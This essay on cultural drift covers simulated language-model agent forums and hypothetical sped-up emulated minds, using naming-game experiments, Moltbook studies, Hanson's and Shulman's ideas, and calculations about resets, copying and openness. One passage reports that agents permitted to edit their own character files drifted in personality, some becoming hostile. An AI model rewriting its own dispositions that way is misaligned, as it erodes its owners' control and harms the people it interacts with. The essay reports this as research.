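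*Agent Drift* (2026) projects that agents' behavior changes faster the more they interact. Its score for how consistently agents behave falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 after about 300. These figures come from a simulation of how agents might behave, not from records of agents at work, so the acceleration may just reflect the simulation's assumptions. The projection is much weaker evidence than the levelling off that Ashery's and Perez's teams observed in actual models.

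### New models and edited instructions

When a company retires a model, the agents that ran on it have to move to another, and their memory files can move with them. In one sense this replaces the whole population at once. Unlike human newcomers, who have to learn a group's customs, the new model can take over all the agents' records of those customs, though its dispositions may differ from the old model's.

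In the naming game, Llama 3 groups that started in agreement on Q kept it. Llama 3.1, released only a few months later in 2024, behaved differently: groups whose memories contained only Q switched to M at once, with no committed agents to push them. The two tests differed slightly in group size and memory length, but moving a settled group from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 would probably have overturned its convention, even with every memory intact.

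Perez's chains also support this, because their end points differed between models. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. The additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant also moved some of the end points. A culture that has levelled off under one model could therefore start changing again under the next, until it levels off at a new end point. On this evidence, such a group would change in steps that follow model releases, which happen on calendar time however fast the agents talk. A group that never received a new model would not go through those steps.

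The effect of new models is harder to see on Moltbook. Li, Han and colleagues subtracted the forum-wide average from each week's posts to remove any shift that a model update might have caused across the whole forum. Posts still became more alike in 32 of the 42 sub-forums, so updates are unlikely to explain the convergence. But the subtraction also removes the data needed to measure how much updates changed the forum as a whole.

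People can also change the agents' instructions without changing the model. *Form Without Function* (2026) followed Moltbook for 40 days. Near the end of that period, the platform changed its standing instructions to prioritize answering replies to an agent's own posts. The records cover only the four days after that, so they don't show whether the agents' habits changed permanently. Such a change would not count as drift, because somebody steered it, though in the records it could look like a sudden change of manners.

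Many agents also have a file, usually called SOUL.md, that describes their character. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which this file determined behaviour far more than social feedback did. Agents resisted influence from one another but responded strongly to edits to the file. Some owners let an agent edit its own file, and the paper cites documented cases in which the personalities of such agents drifted, with some becoming hostile.

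These self-editing agents are probably the closest existing systems to a mind that experience can change. One day's events can alter how they respond the next day, so a long life could change them more than a short one. A closed group of them, running for months on one unchanged model, would test the subjective-time clock much better than Moltbook's other agents can.

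## Applying the evidence to sped-up emulated minds

Any claim about how far the culture of sped-up minds would drift over a thousand lived years must rely on argument or on evidence from people with much shorter lives.

### What Hanson expects of fast minds

The most direct argument is Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (14 July 2024). Hanson expects digital minds to change faster in every respect, with an economy that might double every few months, so he measures their cultural drift relative to that faster pace. He sees no reason to expect their natural rate of drift, measured this way, to differ much from ours. They would inherit roughly our mix of reluctance to change things and admiration for people who campaign for change, but would drift any given cultural distance sooner.

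This reason concerns only what the minds are like. If newcomers set the pace, minds with exactly our temperament could still drift far more slowly than we do, because no new minds would be growing up among them. Hanson himself gives newcomers a large role, writing in another post on Overcoming Bias that each human generation is free to change its culture as adults and that its influence eventually overwhelms that of past generations. A participant in a discussion on the blog went further, arguing that most human value drift comes through new humans.

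It also matters which faster pace one compares drift with. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of that name, describes an economy that doubles every month, where ours takes about 15 years. He expects emulations to have working lives of perhaps a century of their own time, because minds that have adapted to one set of circumstances become harder to adapt to another. He compares this to old software. Slightly younger versions of the same people, trained in slightly newer ways, would then take over. In Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he puts the typical speed at 1,000 times human speed. From these figures one can work out how much would happen in a calendar year:

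| What drift might keep pace with | Amount in one calendar year | Time a human society takes for the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 12 doublings | 180 years |
| Replacement | 10 working lives | 250 years (at 25 years per generation) |
| Lived time | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |

Hanson's claim could therefore mean from 180 to 1,000 years of human drift per calendar year. The middle figure is probably too high, because a slightly younger version of the same person is much less of a newcomer than a child.

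Hanson's emulations also live under conditions that a small closed group would not face. He expects their wages to fall to subsistence level, so that poverty, disease and war would again destroy the cultures that cope badly. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that this kind of competition could even end drift. But competition works by eliminating some cultures and leaving others, so it can't work on a single group with no rivals. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson gives less than one chance in a thousand that his forecast as a whole is completely accurate.

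### One hundred minds for one year

A smaller case is easier to work out. Imagine emulations of 100 different people, all about 40 years old, in a virtual town that runs at a speed-up of 1,000. They talk only to one another. Nobody joins, leaves, dies or makes a copy, and no news arrives from outside. A lived year passes every 8.8 hours, so the human evidence covers only a small part of their calendar year:

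| Human evidence | Time the people lived through | Time the town would need |
|---|---|---|
| An Antarctic winter | About 6 months | 4.4 hours |
| Mars-500 | 520 days | 12.5 hours |
| One General Social Survey panel | 4 years | 35 hours |
| The longest panel data in Lersch's study | 36 years | 13 days |
| The formation of New Zealand English | About 50 years | 18 days |

After a month the members would be older than any human has ever been. There is no direct evidence about the other eleven.

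If generational replacement sets the pace of cultural drift, the town's culture does not drift during the year. Support for a reform might rise by half a percentage point outside, as in the earlier example, and the town would differ from the outside by only that half point. Its members would be about as old-fashioned as someone who has spent a year abroad.

Some change could happen even if no members are replaced. With the stubborn habit from Dyble and Micheletti's model, about 41 of the 100 members would discover the better way on their own within 1,000 lived years. So without generational turnover change would be slow, but it would stop entirely only if nobody ever thought of anything new.

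The result is very different on the interaction clock. If each member recopies a greeting once a week, variation has a half-life of 35 lived weeks, or about six hours of calendar time. A town evenly split between two greetings would agree on one in less than 12 calendar hours, on average. For a habit that people reconsider once every ten years, the half-life is 350 lived years, or about four months of calendar time.

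After that, the pace depends on how often new variants appear. Suppose each member invents a new greeting once per lived century and everyone copies at random. The town's greeting changes about once per lived century, or ten times in the calendar year, by the formula R = u. Each successful greeting takes about 17 hours to spread. A home country with the same habits would have about a 1 per cent chance of changing its greeting in that year.

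This result is fragile, though. With the same supply of new greetings, the conformist group of 25 in Aoki and colleagues' calculation would need about 30 million lived years for a single change, which is 30,000 calendar years even at this speed-up.

The subjective-time clock counts 1,000 lived years. What that means for values depends almost entirely on whether people keep becoming more settled as they grow older. Lersch's panels found changes that averaged about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Here are four ways of continuing from that first decade:

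| How a mind goes on changing | After 10 lived years | After 50 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, in one direction | 0.07 | 0.35 | 7.0 |
| In a random direction each decade | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| By averaging all its impressions since birth | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| With an openness to change that halves every 20 lived years | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The third row needs some explanation. Suppose a member's view is the plain average of everything he or she has met with, and impressions in the town all differ from earlier ones by an amount D. After t years there, a person who arrived at 40 has moved by

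D × t / (40 + t).

The view moves a fifth of D in ten years. If that fifth is 0.07, then D is 0.35, and the view moves 96 per cent of D in a thousand years. It moves towards what the town's experiences support, but not past it.

The last two rows are nearly the same after 50 lived years, so it would be hard to tell them apart even with a panel that followed people for their whole adult lives. The steady row is probably wrong, because a shift of seven standard deviations would take an average person beyond the end of most survey scales, and because adults in the panels and novelists in the fiction study changed less as they got older. (If change in values slowed with time as change in Perreault's artefacts did, the figure after 1,000 years would be about 0.44.) But the people in all these studies had ageing brains and lived in societies full of ageing people. If that is why they changed less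 with age, the lower rows may be wrong too.

In the second row, the members' changes would mostly cancel out. If each of the 100 members drifted independently by 0.70, the town's average would move by only about 0.07, though the members would disagree with one another more than when they arrived.

### A town of copies

If the town's 100 members were all copies of one person, they would begin with the same greeting, the same religion and the same idea of a decent marriage, so random copying would have almost no differences to act on. Each mind would still contain a little variation, since one person may say "burnt" on some days and "burned" on others, and the copies could come to favour different forms. Apart from that, random copying would change nothing in the first six hours of the interaction clock.

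Hanson thinks most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, whom he compares with Nobel Prize winners, Olympic champions and heads of state. A society descended from such people would differ from ours on its first day, much as New Zealand's mixture of settlers differed from any town in Britain, and that difference should not be counted as drift.

Copies are also not independent. If something in the town's life makes one of them lose interest in religion, it may well do the same to the rest. Let ρ be the correlation between the changes in any two members. A group of N members then gives as steady an average as

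N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 100 members and a ρ of 0.1, that is about nine people, and with a ρ of 0.5 it is two. The wandering minds in the second row of the table would then move the town's average by about 0.23 or 0.50 instead of 0.07. Copying therefore removes the variation that the interaction clock works on, but it makes the group's average less stable on the subjective-time clock.

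Nobody knows what ρ would be. It would presumably start high and fall as the copies took up different work and made different friends. If it stayed high, two separate towns of copies might both drift far from the society outside but hardly differ from each other, just as the groups of identical language-model agents all ended up on the letter M.

Making copies can also change a culture very quickly. Suppose one member of the original town has an unusual greeting, and she is copied 100 times. The share of the town using her greeting rises from 1 per cent to just over half without anyone being persuaded to adopt it. Under random copying, the greeting's chance of taking over rises by the same amount. If an employer had her copied because she was a good plumber, the spread of her greeting would be accidental and would count as drift in the broad sense.

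Many copies would leave no trace. One of Hanson's examples is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Each day, a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. Together the copies worked 2,000 hours a day, of which the plumber remembers two. If an argument changed the mind of one of the other 999 copies, it had no later effect on him. Both the interaction clock and the subjective-time clock should therefore exclude time and interactions that nobody remembers, which here means 99.9 per cent of the hours worked.

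### Restoring saved minds

Someone who wanted to prevent drift could deliberately keep resetting emulations to a saved state. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Because copies that have different experiences might come to hold different values, members could agree to be deleted after a short period of work, each replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. Shulman thinks this could provide an army or a police force without ideological drift, and that inspectors who were regularly reset to a saved state could enforce a treaty between countries that didn't trust each other.

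If all 100 members return to their saved states once per lived month, which is every 44 minutes of calendar time, the group goes through 1.2 million replacements, 1,000 lived years and an enormous number of conversations in a calendar year. All three clocks give very high counts, but no member is ever more than a lived month away from the starting point. The clocks are useful measures of drift only if what happens to people, or who replaces them, makes some lasting difference, and the resets prevent that.

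Restoring can work even when it happens rarely and to one member at a time. Let r be the rate at which each member goes back to the saved state and u the rate at which each member invents something new. Random copying doesn't change the expected share p of members who have the original habit, so p settles where the gains from restoring equal the losses from invention:

r × (1 − p) = u × p, which gives p = r / (r + u).

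If members invent a new greeting once per lived century and return to their saved state once per lived decade, the original greeting keeps an average share of about 91 per cent. Even with only one restoration per century, it would keep 50 per cent. Each restored member acts like a newcomer from the past and pulls the others slightly back toward the original greeting.

But culture also exists outside people's heads. If members leave notes for their successors, a restored mind can read how the town now celebrates weddings and do the same. To stop drift completely, someone would have to restore the records too. If only the minds were restored, each reader would start with exactly the same dispositions as the last, so the town might resemble the chains of language-model agents, whose texts changed at first and then levelled off.

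Hanson argues against Shulman in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that a group relying on one saved version gives up much of its innovation, because copies that have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind. He also doubts that anyone can easily separate a mind's values from the rest of it, and thinks that finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources. He points out that species and firms share values closely on a small scale but much less closely on a large one. That is a good objection to a superorganism that covers the world, but it has less force against a closed group of 100.

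For skills that take a long time to learn, Shulman proposes saving a new state after the learning. But the new state would also keep any change of values that came with the skill. Suppose a doctor's copies go back to a saved state every week, and she saves a new state every ten years. The weekly resets stop her values from drifting between saves, but her values can still change from one save to the next. Shulman suggests testing copies for loyalty, and testers could compare each new state with the first one to catch small changes that add up. Whether this would work depends on how easily a test can find a difference in values, a question Hanson raises.

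*AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, takes the idea much further. Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page dates it to 8 October 2022. The three argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed descriptions of values without error, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or longer. They claim only that this is feasible, so culture could still drift rapidly wherever nobody does it.

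Holden Karnofsky argued for the related idea that societies of digital people could stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and lists it among the weakest points of his series.

### Starting younger copies

Hanson's way of dealing with inflexible old minds would bring back replacement, but the newcomers would be saved copies of adults rather than children. A copy of a 25-year-old started in the town's 600th lived year would arrive with the manners and opinions that the society outside had when the copy was saved.

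Such a copy would be new to the town and probably more willing to learn than its oldest residents, but it would also bring back habits the town had given up. A second copy from the same file would arrive with the same habits, because both copies had the same youth. Replacing one with the other might therefore change no more than the second replacement of the reef fish did.

Copies could instead branch off inside the town. If a member saves her state at a lived age of 60 and the town restarts it when she is 160, the younger version already knows the local culture and has missed only the last century of it. This is closest to what Hanson describes. It would probably keep the town flexible without bringing in anyone who saw the culture from outside.

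To get something like a human generation, the town would need minds that grew up there. The Nicaraguan signers who made the grammar more systematic had joined at age ten or younger, which suggests that a saved mind would have to be very young to have the same effect. Raising a ten-year-old to the age of 20 would take less than four calendar days. A town that did this continually could go through 40 generations in a year, and then the generational clock would match the other two.

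Cultural drift also depends on what happens to the old minds. Hanson expects them to retire to a slower speed instead of dying. Grace reports that his middle estimate for the speed of the slowest emulations is a ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, a retired mind would live through about three thousandths of a second per calendar year. For the town's culture, this would be much the same as a death, since the retired member could no longer take part in conversation. But someone could speed the member up again centuries later and ask what the town used to be like, which no human society has been able to do.

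### Adjustable openness

People can't choose how open to new experience they will be at 70, and Hanson assumes that emulations couldn't either. In his scenario, people can turn an emulation on or off, copy it, erase it and change its speed, but they don't understand it well enough to edit it. One reader of Overcoming Bias objects that others can read and rewrite digital minds directly, unlike biological ones. Both could be right at different times, since people could have access to an emulation's file before they understand what is in it.

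Shulman describes a way to change emulated minds without understanding them well. Experimenters could alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, try this on many copies, and keep the few that did better. He expects most of the copies to end up impaired or mentally ill, which is a strong moral objection to the method. Still, if the method worked, people might learn how to make an old mind as open as a young one long before they knew why the change had that effect.

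If openness were adjustable, a town could choose its place in the table of four continuations. It would be nearer to the upper rows if it kept its members as open as they had been at 20, and nearer to the bottom row or below it if it made them less open. It may be difficult to make them less open to new values without also making them less able to learn other things. A mind that could no longer change at all couldn't learn a new job, and wouldn't meet the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation.

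An open group may keep reconsidering how open to be, but a group that closes itself will probably stay closed, because closing makes it less likely to reconsider. Suppose, for illustration, that an open town has a 5 per cent chance of closing in each century its residents live through, and that closed towns never reopen. The chance that it has closed after ten such centuries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. For minds that live through many lifetimes in a year, a small risk per lifetime would add up quickly in calendar time. If this is right, long-lived groups could drift for a while and then stop, keeping whatever culture they had when they closed.

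### When news is rare

The town in the worked case received no news. If it had, outside events would have been a thousand times rarer per lived year. A daily newspaper would have arrived once every 2.7 lived years, and an election held every four years outside would have happened once every 4,000 lived years.

This could matter a great deal for adults' values. If adults mostly revise their views in response to public events, as many seem to have done on gay rights, their values would change less in a town without such events than the panels suggest, and a thousand lived years there would change them less than a thousand years of human history would change the same people.

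The town would have events of its own, such as feuds, love affairs, inventions and new games, and these would happen at the pace of lived time. They may be enough to drive cultural drift. In the 105-day Mars simulation, two men's dislike of the food was an important event for the crew. But 100 people who have known one another for 500 years may not learn much from a quarrel.

A whole civilisation of emulations would be less short of events, because its wars and inventions would also happen at its own speed, though physical things would still hold it back. If the economy doubled every month, a typical emulation would experience one doubling in about 83 subjective years, compared with 15 years for us and about 1,000 for farming societies. Life would feel as if it were changing less than a fifth as fast as it does now. Hanson expects emulations to have religious attitudes like those of farmers,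 and a world that changes slowly within one person's lifetime might be part of the reason.

### What each kind of evidence predicts

The table gives predictions for the original town of 100 different people after one calendar year, with no copying, restoring or editing. Each line shows what one kind of evidence would imply if a given clock were the right one. The table includes predictions even where the evidence fits the clock badly.

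| Evidence | If replacement sets the pace | If interaction sets the pace | If lived time sets the pace | What the transfer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | No change, though real crews shifted slightly without newcomers | 2,000 Antarctic winters' worth of talk, so accents become more alike and perhaps audibly different from those outside | About 700 Mars-500 missions' worth of change in values, but far less if the rate falls as it did in artefacts | Shifts that begin in a few months continue when nobody goes home |
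| Settlements | No new dialect or grammar, because no children arrive | A new dialect from the founders' mixture within weeks, then slower change | Twenty times the period in which New Zealand English formed, with change at every stage | Adult minds learn from one another as readily as children do |
| Panels | Values stay close to where they were, and the society outside moves by one year | Little change, since thousands of conversations in four years changed few people's values | A shift of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 standard deviations | The course of openness in the first 100 years of life shows what it does in the next 900 |
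| Experiments | Old habits survive in most groups, as they did in eight of the nine fixed groups of great tits | Quick agreement on anything new, after which the custom holds | Old habits grow stronger with practice | Values behave like ways of opening a door or names for a face |
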